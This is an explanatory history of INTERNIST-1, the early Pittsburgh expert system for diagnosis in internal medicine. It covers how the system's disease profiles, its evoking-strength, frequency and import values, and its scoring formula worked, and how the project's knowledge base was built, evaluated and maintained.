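# INTERNIST-1 and the Early Computer Programs for Medical Diagnosis: How They Worked and How They Were Judged

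## Diagnosis as a task for computers, and the Pittsburgh project

INTERNIST-1 was a computer program for diagnosing diseases in internal medicine, the branch of medicine that treats adult illness mostly without surgery. Jack Myers, a physician, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, began the work at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s, and Randolph Miller soon joined them as a medical student. A user typed in a patient's symptoms and test results. The program ranked the diseases that might explain them, asked for more information and, once one disease ranked far enough above the others, printed a conclusion. It could then look for a second disease in the same patient. In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) reported that the program covered more than 500 diseases, which had taken 15 person-years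 to describe. They judged it still too unreliable for clinical use, and it remained a research tool.

INTERNIST-1 is an expert system, a program that reasons from specialist knowledge that people have written down. Most present-day artificial intelligence learns from data instead.

### What a diagnosis involves

A diagnosis names the disease or diseases causing a patient's illness. The doctor starts from findings, which in this report means any patient data a program can use: symptoms, signs seen on examination, facts from the patient's history and test results. A single finding is seldom enough to identify the disease. Fever, for example, occurs in infections of every type, in many cancers and in disorders of the blood and the immune system. The doctor therefore makes a list of the diseases that could explain the findings, called a differential diagnosis, and asks further questions to shorten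 it. Pople (1982), in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, gave the example of asking a feverish patient about shaking chills. If the patient has had them, the search usually narrows to infections.

A good list also permits reasoning by elimination. If the illness must be X, Y or Z, and tests exclude X and Y, the doctor can conclude Z without direct proof, which spares the patient a test that may be costly or dangerous. This works only if the list includes the true disease. Pople drew on psychological studies in which experienced doctors formed their first hypotheses early in the interview, from very few facts, and so turned an open question (what is wrong with this patient?) into a closed one. This makes the work manageable but carries a risk, because people tend to hold on to their first version of a problem even against strong evidence. Miller (2010),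 in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, described diagnosis as a process that may take a long time and may include a trial of treatment, to see whether the patient responds as expected for a particular disease.

Doctors practise this reasoning in public at the clinicopathological conference, or CPC. An expert receives the record of a hard case and works out a diagnosis, and a pathologist then reveals the correct one. The *New England Journal of Medicine* prints such cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital. CPCs supplied the Pittsburgh project with much of its material because they combine detailed data with a known diagnosis.

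### Programs before the Pittsburgh project

Efforts to standardise diagnosis began on paper. In 1947 the psychiatrist Keeve Brodman and a few colleagues at Cornell started work on the Cornell Medical Index, a form with 195 yes-no questions. *Andrew Lea publishes in Isis Journal of the History of Science Society* (Johns Hopkins History of Medicine, 2019) outlines its history. Brodman later turned to computers with a system called the Medical Data Screen. Questionnaires of this kind were meant to save busy doctors from taking long patient histories. *Don't Mind Me* (Cummings, 2024), a review of Lea's history of computer diagnosis, notes that translation problems and cultural differences made patients' answers much less uniform than the designers had hoped.

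Another Cornell team used an IBM 704 computer to study blood diseases. According to *Digital Futures Past* (2019), the haematologist B. J. Davis presented the results at an IBM symposium in 1959. The computer sorted patients' symptoms and signs into clusters, which largely matched the diseases in the textbooks. Davis hoped that computers would eventually use raw data to revise the textbook categories. The Pittsburgh group would instead start from the published literature.

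Also in 1959, Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted set out a programme for the field in *Science*. Symbolic logic would exclude the diseases that contradicted the findings, probability theory would rank those that remained, and a formal theory of values would guide the choice of treatment. Much of the next decade's work fits this scheme. Some groups wrote flowcharts, in which each answer determines the next question. Others used statistics, or pattern-recognition methods that reduced a patient's findings to a score. Howard Bleich's 1969 program for disturbances of the body's acids and salts combined logical steps with biochemical formulas. In *Artificial Intelligence Methods and Systems for Medical Consultation*, Kulikowski surveyed this literature, which he estimated at nearly 2,000 articles. Automated reading of electrocardiograms had become routine, but few other systems had got past the prototype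 stage. Kulikowski also objected that the statistical and pattern-recognition programs were a "black box", because they gave only a score as the reason for preferring one diagnosis to another.

Pople found a deeper fault in how these programs framed the problem. Nearly all of them worked from a fixed list of diseases and assumed that the patient had exactly one disease on it. For example, a program using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on evidence, multiplies how common each disease is by how often it produces the observed findings, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the list holds three causes of abdominal pain and the patient has a fourth, the program still divides the whole probability among the three. It also cannot handle a patient with two diseases unless the programmer enters every pair of diseases as a separate item, and 500 diseases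 make 124,750 pairs.

The assumption does little harm in a well-chosen field, and Pople granted that such programs often did as well there as experienced clinicians. But the user had to choose the field, and a doctor who already had the right differential diagnosis seldom needed a consultant, because what makes a case difficult is not knowing which diseases to consider.

Many people at the time blamed the poor uptake on doctors' dislike of computers. Lea (2023), in *Digitizing Diagnosis*, reports that pioneers of medical computing complained of a "computer allergy" worse among physicians than in any other profession. Pople knew this argument but preferred that of the physician Alvan Feinstein, who held that the models did not address the problems doctors had. Good results and few users fit either explanation, and Pople had a rival design to recommend. But a group at Tufts and MIT also found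 fault with the methods. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, wrote that the flowcharts, Boolean algebra, pattern matching and decision analysis of the 1960s had proved of little or no practical value except in extremely narrow fields. They added that in the early 1970s researchers turned to studying how experienced clinicians solve problems.

### Myers, Pople and Miller

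Myers was an unusually good subject for such a study. He had chaired the Department of Medicine at Pittsburgh from 1955 to 1970, had a photographic memory, and regularly spent 20 hours a week in the library. According to Miller, the best clinicians brought him their hardest cases. Myers often said that early in his career, one person could still master everything established in internal medicine.

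By 1970 he no longer believed this. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers gave two reasons for the project. Knowledge of internal medicine had grown far too large for any single person, and busy doctors often failed to think of the right disease, especially a rare one, even when they knew the facts that pointed to it. He thought a computer's large memory was an obvious solution to the first problem, but he only wondered whether it might help with the second. To help with the second, a program would have to use the findings to suggest diseases that the doctor had not thought of, rather than only store facts for the doctor to look up.

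Myers knew no more about computers than the average layman. He took his idea to Gerhard Werner, the chairman of pharmacology, who was trying with Pople's help to model the brain stem on a computer and was making little progress. Werner advised him to use artificial intelligence, and Pople soon moved to the new project. Pople had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. He had also worked closely with the psychologist Herbert Simon and learned protocol analysis from him. In this method, a researcher asks experts to think aloud while they solve a problem and works out their method from what they say.

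Miller arrived in March 1973, during his second year of medical school. He had a degree in physics and had been programming since high school, and he served as a translator between the other two. In 1974–75 he took a year away from his studies and helped build the editing program that Myers used to enter medical knowledge.

### The first program and why it failed

Pople knew nothing about medicine, so the collaboration began with Myers working through dozens of CPCs. At each small step he had to explain what a piece of information meant and why it made him consider a certain disease. Myers compared the experience to psychoanalysis. Colleagues nicknamed the project "Jack in the box".

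From these sessions Pople wrote a program in the language LISP that reasoned from causes. He called the method abduction, a term from the philosopher Charles Peirce for reasoning from an observed fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. Pople, in *On the Mechanization of Abductive Logic*, a conference paper of 1973, worked through a small example. The patient has chills and pain in the right upper part of the abdomen. The program holds five statements:

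- Chills could come from an inflammatory process somewhere in the body.
- Pain in a region could come from a process in some structure located there.
- An abscess is inflammatory.
- The liver lies in the right upper abdomen.
- Jaundice could come from a process in the liver.

The program works backwards from each finding. The chills lead to an unknown inflammatory process at an unknown site, and the pain leads to an unknown process at a site in the right upper abdomen. Because both describe an unknown process at a site not yet identified, the program merges them into one hypothesis and then looks for a specific process and site. An abscess accounts for the inflammation and the liver fits the location, so the diagnosis is a liver abscess. From this the program predicts jaundice, which the doctor can look for, and it repeats the process with the doctor's answer. To limit its guesses, the program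 takes a hypothesis seriously only if at least two findings lead to it, and it prefers hypotheses that explain more findings.

The method broke down on real cases. Myers recalled that the program was very slow and often got stuck in loops. Miller explained that running time grew exponentially with the number of findings because nothing limited the search. If each finding had only ten possible causal histories, six findings would allow a million combinations. The program also looked for a single explanation for all the findings, so it never settled on an answer when the patient had two unrelated diseases or a finding that no disease explained.

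Myers thought his own teaching had contributed to the trouble. He had spelled out for Pople anatomy and physiology that a diagnostician rarely needs to think about. He later illustrated such "subconscious" knowledge with the fact that the liver is in the right upper part of the abdomen, which is one of the five statements in Pople's example. Protocol analysis had recorded what Myers needed to tell a beginner, which was more than he used himself.

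At Myers's suggestion, the group changed to a more empirical design. The new program linked each finding directly to the diseases in which doctors had reported it, with no chain of causes in between. Each disease had a profile, a list of its findings with numbers attached, and the program compared the patient with these profiles. Pople acknowledged that the change had made the program less precise about which disease accounted for which finding.

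The participants' dates for the change differ slightly. Myers dated the basic structure to 1972. Miller remembered that Myers and Pople were just abandoning the old approach when he arrived in March 1973, and Pople was still presenting the causal method at a conference that year. The change probably happened over both years. Pople dated the first demonstration of the new system to 1974. By 1975 the system covered about half of the major diseases of internal medicine, according to *DIALOG* (Pople, Myers and Miller, 1975).

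### The names and the shared computers

The project's first name was DIALOG, short for "diagnostic logic". The group had to drop it after lawyers wrote to point out that the aerospace company Lockheed already had a system called DIALOG. They chose INTERNIST instead, but the American Society of Internal Medicine objected that it published a journal called *The Internist*. Myers and his colleagues added the numeral one rather than dispute the objection.

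The group relied on computers that it shared with others. It began on PROPHET, a computer in Boston that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) maintained for drug research, where Myers felt they were "interlopers". SUMEX-AIM, an NIH-funded computer at Stanford University for artificial intelligence in medicine and biology, suited the group better. It opened to users in the summer of 1974. Half of its capacity went to Stanford's medical school and half to groups elsewhere, who reached it over early computer networks. Myers would dictate at a terminal in Pittsburgh while his assistant Roseann Thomas typed. The first connections ran at 110 baud, or about ten characters a second.

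SUMEX-AIM also put the group in touch with others building medical programs. At a workshop in June 1975, the Pittsburgh team presented its system, then still called DIALOG, alongside MYCIN, a Stanford program that gave advice on bacterial infections, and the Present Illness Program from MIT and Tufts. Rutgers University's *Proceedings of the First Annual A.I.M. Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Workshop* (1975) credits DIALOG with competence "comparable to that of the skilled clinician". The group had no systematic evidence for this at the time and published its first systematic evaluation seven years later.

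### In what sense INTERNIST-1 was "rule-based"

INTERNIST-1 compared a patient's findings with stored profiles of diseases and scored the match, so it was not a rule-based system in the strict sense, though writers often call it one. Schwartz and colleagues grouped it with the Present Illness Program and distinguished this approach from rule-based systems such as MYCIN, which were developed in parallel in the 1970s. A rule-based system holds its knowledge as separate if-then rules and links them in chains. For example, one rule might state that if the patient has an organism that requires treatment, the program should find the best treatment. The program then looks for other rules that can establish whether such an organism is present.

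People also use "rule-based" loosely for any program whose knowledge was written by hand, and INTERNIST-1 was rule-based in that sense. In 1987 Schwartz and colleagues were already complaining that most physicians treated "rule-based" and "artificial intelligence" as nearly the same thing. INTERNIST-1 did follow some general rules of procedure, for example to decide whether two diseases were competing diagnoses, but these rules were the same for every disease and contained no medical facts.

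This distinction matters for a program meant to cover a whole branch of medicine, because anyone adding a rule to a rule-based system has to foresee how it will interact with all the others. Schwartz and colleagues observed that additions often disturbed the existing rules in unexpected ways. Adding a disease to INTERNIST-1 mostly meant writing a new list of findings.

Users of INTERNIST-1 could enter findings in any order, and the program scored the diseases again after each round of questions. Some summaries call it a decision tree, but this is hard to defend because a decision tree fixes the first question and lets each answer determine the next. The confusion may come from the program's hierarchy of diseases, which placed viral hepatitis, for example, under infections of the liver cells, and these under diseases of the liver. Miller and colleagues had at first expected to use this hierarchy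 to group competing diagnoses, but it proved too rigid. Infectious mononucleosis is an infection of both the liver and the lymph nodes, yet the hierarchy had room for it in only one place. The program therefore put together a new group of competing diagnoses for each patient.

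## How medical knowledge was written down

The disease profiles contained most of INTERNIST-1's medical knowledge. Each profile listed a disease's symptoms, signs and test results, as well as who tends to get it, such as men or people over 55, and what makes it more likely, such as heavy drinking. Each finding in a profile had two numbers specific to that disease. It also had a third number that was the same for every disease.

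### The three numbers

Evoking strength is how strongly a doctor who sees a finding should consider the disease as its explanation. Frequency is an estimate of how often patients with the disease have the finding. Import is how necessary it is to explain the finding, whatever the final diagnosis. Miller and colleagues defined every value in words, which the table paraphrases.

| Value | Evoking strength | Frequency | Import |
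|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finding too common to suggest any disease | (not used) | (not used) |
| 1 | Disease is a rare or unusual cause of the finding | Finding is rare in the disease | Usually unimportant, common in healthy people |
| 2 | Disease causes a substantial minority of instances | Present in a substantial minority of cases | Sometimes important, often ignorable |
| 3 | Disease is the most common cause, but not overwhelmingly | Present in about half of cases | Of medium importance, but may be an unreliable guide to any one disease |
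| 4 | Disease is the overwhelming cause | Present in a substantial majority of cases | Doctors can only rarely disregard it |
| 5 | Finding occurs only in this disease | Present in essentially all cases | A final diagnosis must explain it |

Evoking strength and frequency are easy to confuse because both connect one disease with one finding. Suppose a town has 10 patients with a rare liver disease and 100 with a common one. Jaundice, a yellowing of the skin, affects 8 of the 10 and 20 of the 100. The frequency of jaundice is high in the rare disease (a 4) and low in the common one (a 2). But 20 of the town's 28 jaundiced people have the common disease, so jaundice evokes it more strongly (a 3) than the rare one (a 2).

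Evoking strength depends on how common each disease is, as well as on how often it produces the finding. Miller compared evoking strength to the positive predictive value of a test, the share of people with a positive result who have the disease. He compared frequency to sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive. Pople agreed that frequency could be compared to a probability but thought the comparison was only approximate for evoking strength.

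Myers illustrated import with a massively enlarged spleen, rated 5, and loss of appetite, rated 1. A doctor can leave a poor appetite unexplained at the end of a case, but must account for the enlarged spleen. The program converted all three numbers into points when it ranked diseases.

### Reading a profile

The 1982 paper on INTERNIST-1 printed one profile as a sample. It describes alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver that heavy drinking causes, and it has more than 70 findings. They begin with the patient's history and continue through symptoms and physical signs to blood tests and finally liver biopsy, in which a doctor removes a piece of the liver to examine under a microscope. These are eight of the lines, with the abbreviations written out:

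| Finding | Evoking strength | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| History of chronic alcoholism | 2 | 4 |
| Fever | 0 | 4 |
| Jaundice | 1 | 3 |
| Liver enzyme SGOT between 120 and 400 | 2 | 3 |
| Liver enzyme SGOT above 400 | 1 | 2 |
| Slow clearance of the dye BSP from the blood | 1 | 5 |
| Biopsy: Mallory bodies (clumps of protein in liver cells) | 3 | 3 |
| Biopsy: white blood cells of one type (neutrophils) around the portal veins | 3 | 5 |

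Most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have a fever, but fever has so many causes that it is no reason to suspect this disease. About half have jaundice, though alcoholic hepatitis is an unusual cause of it. The dye test shows most clearly why a profile needs both numbers. Almost every patient clears the dye slowly, so a normal result is strong evidence against the diagnosis, but many other liver disorders also slow clearance, so an abnormal result is only weak evidence for it.

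SGOT is an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged cells. The program could not handle continuous measurements, so the compilers divided them into ranges and treated each range as a separate finding. A reading above 400 is less common in alcoholic hepatitis than a moderate rise, and it is weaker evidence for the disease.

No finding in this profile has an evoking strength above 3, and the only two that reach 3 come from a biopsy. No bedside finding or blood test would come close to establishing the diagnosis alone, so diagnosing alcoholic hepatitis required adding together many moderate pieces of evidence.

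By the printed definition, the evoking strength of 2 for alcoholism would mean that alcoholic hepatitis causes a substantial minority of cases of alcoholism, which has the causation backwards. The profiles mixed factors that lead to a disease with findings that result from it, and for factors that lead to a disease, the evoking strength can only mean that the history suggests the disease. This mixing later caused wrong conclusions. The frequency is 4 rather than 5, even though drinking causes alcoholic hepatitis by definition, presumably because some patients do not admit to drinking.

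### From a finding to its possible causes

The profiles were organized by disease, but a doctor with a new patient starts from findings, so a computer program inverted them. For jaundice, for example, it listed every disease whose profile included jaundice, along with the evoking strength recorded there. Repeating this for every other finding produced thousands of differential diagnoses that nobody had to write by hand. If every disease in a category could explain a finding, the list could name the category instead of the individual diseases.

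Henrion later worked on a probabilistic version of the same material, and in *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (1991) counted more than 40,000 disease-finding pairs across some 4,000 findings. That is an average of about ten possible diseases per finding, though a symptom like fever would have far more.

If the compilers left a finding out of a disease's profile, the disease was also missing from that finding's inverted list. Myers explained that the program then treated the finding as one that never occurs in the disease, so when a patient with the disease had that finding, the correct diagnosis scored lower. He considered the need for complete and accurate profiles the most important lesson of the project's first decade. Running the program on many cases revealed a good number of omissions.

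Each finding in INTERNIST-1 had a standard name, which users had to type exactly. The name gave the site, then the nature of the finding, then any details, as in "abdomen pain right upper quadrant". Quick Medical Reference (QMR), its successor for personal computers, used the same profiles but accepted abbreviated and reordered words, so it recognised "PAI ABD RUQ" as the same finding.

 

### Links, properties and the hierarchy

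Links recorded how diseases relate to one another. Myers described four main types:

- One disease precedes another, as acute rheumatic fever precedes early rheumatic disease of the heart valves.
- One disease predisposes to another, as AIDS does to pneumocystis pneumonia.
- One disease causes another, as inflamed and clotted leg veins may cause a clot in the lungs.
- Two diseases coincide more often than chance would predict, for reasons medicine has not worked out. Hashimoto's thyroiditis and pernicious anaemia are an example.

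Links carried two numbers similar to evoking strength and frequency. In the sample profile, alcoholic hepatitis is listed as preceding one form of cirrhosis, with the numbers 2 and 3. If these are read like evoking strength and frequency, about half of patients with the hepatitis develop this cirrhosis, and a substantial minority of cases of this cirrhosis follow the hepatitis.

Diseases that affect the whole body have very long profiles, so they could explain more findings and tended to outrank diseases of a single organ. To correct this, Myers and his colleagues divided such diseases into parts. Lupus of the kidney and lupus of the brain, for instance, became separate entries that competed with other diseases of the same organ. The group added a fifth type of link, called "systemic", to tie each part to the parent disease.

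Some entries described states that many diseases can produce, such as heart failure and portal hypertension (high pressure in the veins leading to the liver), rather than diseases in the ordinary sense. These entries had their own profiles and links, and they preserved a little of the causal reasoning that the group had otherwise given up. Pople explained that the group deliberately kept these entries few because long searches through chains of causes had made the first program fail.

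The knowledge base also recorded how findings relate to one another. For example, men do not have scanty menstrual periods, so the program should infer that a patient who has them is female, and should never ask a man about them. The group called facts of this kind "properties" and had to type them in one at a time. Some properties governed the order of questions or kept the program from suggesting bad practice. Enlarged lymph nodes were a prerequisite for a biopsy of a node near the skin, because doctors do not usually take one otherwise. Myers called the opposite an "unrequisite", such as a count below 50,000 for platelets, the blood cells that help stop bleeding, which makes a needle biopsy of the liver inadvisable. Masarie, Miller and Myers (1985), in *INTERNIST-I properties*, credited these entries with giving the program "a measure of common sense".

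The hierarchy of diseases was the least successful part of the design. Infectious mononucleosis, which belongs under both the liver and the lymph nodes, was listed only under the lymph nodes. Pople illustrated the problem with a patient who has jaundice, itching, pale stools and raised levels of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase. These findings are typical of cholestasis, or obstructed flow of bile, which had its own category in the hierarchy. But that category held only the diseases that mainly take this form. Alcoholic hepatitis, which sometimes takes this form, was listed under inflammation of the liver cells, and primary biliary cirrhosis was under scarring of the liver. A program that chose the cholestasis category and then considered only the diseases in it would have excluded both.

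Allowing each disease to appear in several places in the classification would have helped with mononucleosis. It would have helped less with alcoholic hepatitis, which Miller and colleagues noted may block the flow of bile in one patient and destroy large numbers of liver cells in another. The right category for alcoholic hepatitis depends on the patient, so no fixed classification of diseases can determine it.

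### The size of the collection

In 1982 the knowledge base, made up of the profiles, links and properties, held about 3,550 findings, 2,600 links and 6,500 relations among findings. Miller and colleagues estimated that its 500 or so diseases made up 70 to 75 per cent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. The program could not reach a diagnosis that had no profile, so by that estimate at least a quarter of the major diagnoses were still out of its range.

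The number of diseases grew slowly after that. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (1986) reported 570 in *The INTERNIST-1/QUICK MEDICAL REFERENCE Project*. Henrion reported 576 in 1991, out of an estimated 750 in internal medicine, and put the work at about 25 person-years. By 2010, according to Miller, the number of findings had reached 5,000 and the work about 50 person-years. The first 15 person-years had produced some 500 disease profiles, and the next ten added only about 70. Much of the later effort probably went into revising existing material.

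### Making a profile

Myers decided to base the profiles on published research, although he had a better memory than most experts and could have written them from it. Builders of expert systems at the time usually interviewed an expert and turned the answers into a program. Miller regards the work as one of the earliest projects in what doctors now call evidence-based medicine.

Senior medical students, hospital doctors in training and faculty members did much of the work as volunteers. Each volunteer chose a disease that had no profile yet, read about it in textbooks, and then collected 50 to 250 journal articles. The reading usually took two to four weeks of full-time work. A finding could enter the profile only if two separate groups had reported it from patients they had seen themselves. This rule excluded claims that authors had copied from one another.

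The volunteer then consulted specialists, in Pittsburgh or elsewhere, about gaps and contradictions in the literature. The resulting draft had an average of 85 findings, with a range of 25 to 250, and usually eight to ten links. Myers led a seminar that reviewed the draft and checked its terms and numbers against the profiles of similar diseases. The volunteer often had to return to the library to follow up on something Myers remembered.

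At two to four weeks each, 500 profiles would take roughly 20 to 40 person-years, but the 1982 paper gives a total of 15 person-years for the whole knowledge base. Either many of the early profiles took less time or the total left out some of the volunteers' work.

After the seminar, the team compared the new profile with those of related diseases already in the computer. They might notice, for example, that the profile of widespread tuberculosis included findings in the urinary and genital organs, while the new profile of widespread candida infection did not. They then searched the literature to learn whether the difference was real. Myers next tested the profile on an invented patient with every feature that textbooks emphasise, and then on difficult published cases and local ones.

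When the program missed a well-documented diagnosis, Myers performed what Miller calls an "autopsy on the system". He could fill gaps in a profile only with facts from the literature, and would not adjust a number just to make the program get a case right. This guarded against profiles that fitted the test cases but failed on new patients, although which gaps he looked for still depended on the cases. The team ran about 2,000 cases in the first two decades, and every two or three years it reran all the textbook cases to check that later changes had done no harm.

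New diseases needed a different approach. After Legionnaires' disease appeared in 1976, doctors at first published only reports of individual patients, so the first profile had to combine them. Myers rebuilt the profile from the beginning after larger studies were published in 1979 and 1980.

### What came from the literature and what from judgement

Frequencies came mainly from the articles. If 15 of the 31 patients in a report had a fever, about half of cases, fever was given a frequency of 3. From 1988, contributors had a program called QMR-KAT that stored such counts with their sources, averaged them and suggested a frequency.

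Evoking strengths came mostly from Myers and other senior clinicians, partly because of how doctors publish. A typical article describes a series of patients with one disease, which shows how often each finding occurs in it. To calculate an evoking strength, a researcher would need a large group of patients with one finding and a reliable diagnosis for each, or good figures on how common every possible cause is. The knowledge base had no figures for how common diseases were, so Henrion had to estimate them from hospital discharge records.

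Assigning strengths became easier once about half the profiles existed, because a contributor could look up a finding's inverted list and see the strengths already given to other diseases. The definitions also imposed some limits, since only one disease can be the overwhelming cause of a finding. These checks made the strengths more consistent with one another but could not show that they were correct.

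The project's accounts differ on how well the literature supported the frequencies. Miller wrote in 2010 that they rested firmly on the literature, but in 1982 he and his colleagues had called all three numbers "judgmental" because in most cases the literature contained no true quantitative information. These statements could both be true if the published counts were patchy or inconsistent and someone had to decide which value from 1 to 5 fitted them best. According to Henrion, a study by Heckerman and Miller showed that the frequencies rose fairly reliably with the actual probability of a finding in a disease. Evoking strengths were harder to interpret. In *Towards a Better Understanding of the INTERNIST-1 Knowledge Base*, Heckerman and Miller considered two probabilistic meanings, one based on the definition and one on how the program used the number, and devised an experiment to test whether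 either was valid.

### Whether other doctors would write the same profile

Because so many volunteers worked on the profiles, a profile might have reflected the person who wrote it rather than the disease. In *Evaluating Consensus Among Physicians in Medical Knowledge Base Construction*, Giuse, Giuse and colleagues (1993) asked seven specialists in internal medicine, each at a different site, to independently profile acute perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney. All seven used QMR-KAT and received the same 109 articles, published between 1906 and 1987. They chose the findings, estimated both numbers for each one and rated how relevant each article was.

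All seven physicians chose the same finding 78.6 times as often as chance would predict. Exactly six agreed 9.8 times as often as chance would predict, and five agreed 1.6 times as often. The physicians were most likely to agree on findings that occur in most patients with the disease. Those who relied on different articles from the rest also tended to choose different findings. Giuse and colleagues concluded that, with suitable guidance, physicians can extract information from the literature reproducibly.

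The agreement was clearly real, but the figure of 78.6 is less decisive than it sounds, because seven people seldom agree by chance. If each physician had picked half of the possible findings at random, all seven would have picked a given one less than 1 per cent of the time, so a ratio of 78.6 would mean unanimous agreement on about 61 per cent of the findings. If each had picked 40 per cent, the same ratio would mean unanimous agreement on only about 13 per cent. The ratios also measure agreement only on which findings to select, not on the evoking strengths, which depended most on judgement.

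The study's conditions were also favourable. The organisers had already searched for articles, a task that a volunteer in Pittsburgh had to do alone, and the software enforced consistent habits that contributors in the 1970s had to learn from Myers. The study is good evidence that the method could work without him, but weaker evidence about the hundreds of profiles written before the software existed.

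### How fast medical knowledge ages

A finished profile still needed updating. Myers worked on the knowledge base almost daily, using a printout of several hundred pages that Miller produced for him each month. The team added new facts as they appeared in journals and reviewed the literature on each disease again every five to ten years.

Miller argued that building and maintaining the knowledge base was feasible only because the project dealt with diagnosis. Knowledge of the symptoms and signs of untreated disease changes very little, and he put its half-life at decades to centuries. Drugs and opinions about the best treatment change within a few years. A collection of the best treatments for every disease in internal medicine would therefore take far more work to build and keep current than a collection of findings. He also argued against including the latest theories of how diseases arise,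 since experts disagree about them and they soon change. He cited the Hepatitis Knowledge Base, a 1970s project, as an example of the problem.

Miller estimated from the project's experience that the known findings of a typical disease change by 1 to 3 per cent a year. At that rate, half of a disease's profile would change in roughly 23 to 69 years.

*Evaluation of Long-Term Maintenance of a Large Medical Knowledge Base* (Giuse, Giuse and Miller, 1995) partly supports Miller's estimate. Five physicians who had not built the original knowledge base updated 15 profiles, and a review group corrected their work. The process changed 16 per cent of the entries. If the profiles had gone five to ten years without a full review, that is between 1.6 and 3.2 per cent a year, close to Miller's estimate. But the share varied widely between profiles, and in one the updates affected 95 per cent of the entries.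 Laboratory findings changed much more often than symptoms, signs or items of history. The stability that Miller described therefore applies mainly to what doctors learn by questioning and examining patients, while medicine has come to depend more and more on tests.

Nobody in the project measured how quickly a comparable collection of treatments would go out of date, so the contrast with diagnostic knowledge rests on general experience of medicine. It is plausible, since a new drug can replace an old one in a few years while pneumonia still causes fever and a cough. Evoking strengths are the exception within diagnosis because they depend on how common diseases are. When a new disease spreads, the evoking strength of a familiar finding can change for every other disease that causes it, even though those diseases still produce the same findings.

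## How diseases were scored and sorted into rivals

INTERNIST-1 turned the numbers in its disease profiles into a score for each disease, and then compared the leading disease only with its competitors.

### From findings to candidates

The user entered the findings the patient had, then those that doctors had looked for and not found. For each finding present, the program fetched the inverted list of diseases that could cause it and added them to a master list of candidates. Sherman (1981) wrote in *A Comparative Study of Computer-Aided Clinical Diagnosis of Birth Defects* that a finding could put a disease on the list only if its evoking strength for that disease was above 0. For example, fever alone could not put alcoholic hepatitis on the list, but jaundice could, and fever then added a little to the disease's score.

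A candidate could also be a whole category of diseases, which the program replaced with the individual diseases once a new finding separated them.

These rules produced long lists of candidates. Sherman, a master's student at MIT, wrote his own versions of INTERNIST-1 and the Present Illness Program (PIP) and gave both the same knowledge of 50 birth defects to compare their methods on 35 patients. After an average of 14 findings, his INTERNIST-1 had 23 candidates and his PIP had five. A physician judged 17 of the 23 plainly unsuitable, compared with one or two of PIP's five. PIP's list was shorter mainly because only a few hand-picked findings could make each disease a candidate.

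INTERNIST-1's extra candidates were of little benefit. Its initial list included the correct disease for all 35 patients, while PIP's included it for 34 and added the last one after two questions. Requiring a higher evoking strength did not work as well as using hand-picked findings. When Sherman raised the minimum to 3, the average list shrank to about three candidates but left out the correct disease for some patients. INTERNIST-1 therefore depended on its scores to rank unsuitable candidates lower.

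### Four lists and a score

For each candidate, the program kept four lists:

- Explained: findings that the patient had and that appeared in the disease's profile.
- Expected but absent: findings in the profile that the patient was known not to have.
- Unexplained: findings that the patient had but that were missing from the profile.
- Unknown: findings in the profile that nobody had yet checked.

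The unknown findings did not affect the score, but the program used them to choose its questions. Until the program had settled on a diagnosis, an unexplained finding counted against every candidate disease that did not explain it, even though the finding could be a false lead or a sign of a second disease.

The score was a simple sum:

Score = E − A − U + L

E is the total points for explained findings, A the total for expected findings that were absent, and U the total for unexplained findings. L is a bonus for a link to a disease that the program had already diagnosed in the same patient, so it was zero at the start. Miller and colleagues published the points for each value:

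| Value | Evoking strength of an explained finding | Frequency of an absent finding | Import of an unexplained finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | (not used) | (not used) |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

The link bonus was 20 times the link's frequency number, so it ranged from 20 to 100 points.

The points rise much faster than the evoking strengths. Pople explained that the people who assigned the strengths regarded two findings of strength 4 as equal to one of strength 5, and two of strength 3 as equal to one of strength 4. The points therefore double with each step at the upper end of the scale. On the published scale, 20 findings of strength 1 count as much as one finding of strength 5, which occurs in no other disease, whereas only five would have been needed if the program had added the evoking strengths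 themselves.

But twenty weak findings are not unusual in a thoroughly examined patient. Pople reported that many minor findings sometimes outweighed a few specific and important ones, which led the program to investigate the wrong problem first. Closely related findings made this worse because each was scored separately.

The penalties were smaller than the rewards. The absence of a finding with a frequency of 5 subtracted only 30 points, so a disease could lack a nearly universal finding and still rank first. PIP, by contrast, could list some findings as required for a disease, and it dropped the disease if one was absent. INTERNIST-1 was less likely to reject a disease because of a mistaken test result or an unusual patient, but it also kept considering some diseases that a doctor would have ruled out.

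### A worked example

Suppose a patient has seven of the findings in the printed profile of alcoholic hepatitis but no tenderness in the right upper abdomen, which most people with the disease have. The patient also has one finding that is not in the profile, with an import of 3.

| Finding | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| History of chronic alcoholism | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| SGOT between 120 and 400 | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
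| Spider angiomata (small, spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin) | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Red palms | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Fever | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Loss of appetite | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| No tenderness in the right upper abdomen | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| One unexplained finding | Import 3 | −10 |
| **Score** | | **15** |

The disease gains 40 points for the findings it explains and loses 25 in penalties. Fever and loss of appetite together add only 2 points, but if the patient had no fever, the disease would lose 15 points instead of gaining 1.

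The BSP dye test is even more lopsided, because slow clearance would add 4 points and normal clearance would subtract 30. A liver biopsy could move the score a long way in either direction, from 15 up to 35 if it showed neutrophils around the portal veins, or down to −15 if it showed none.

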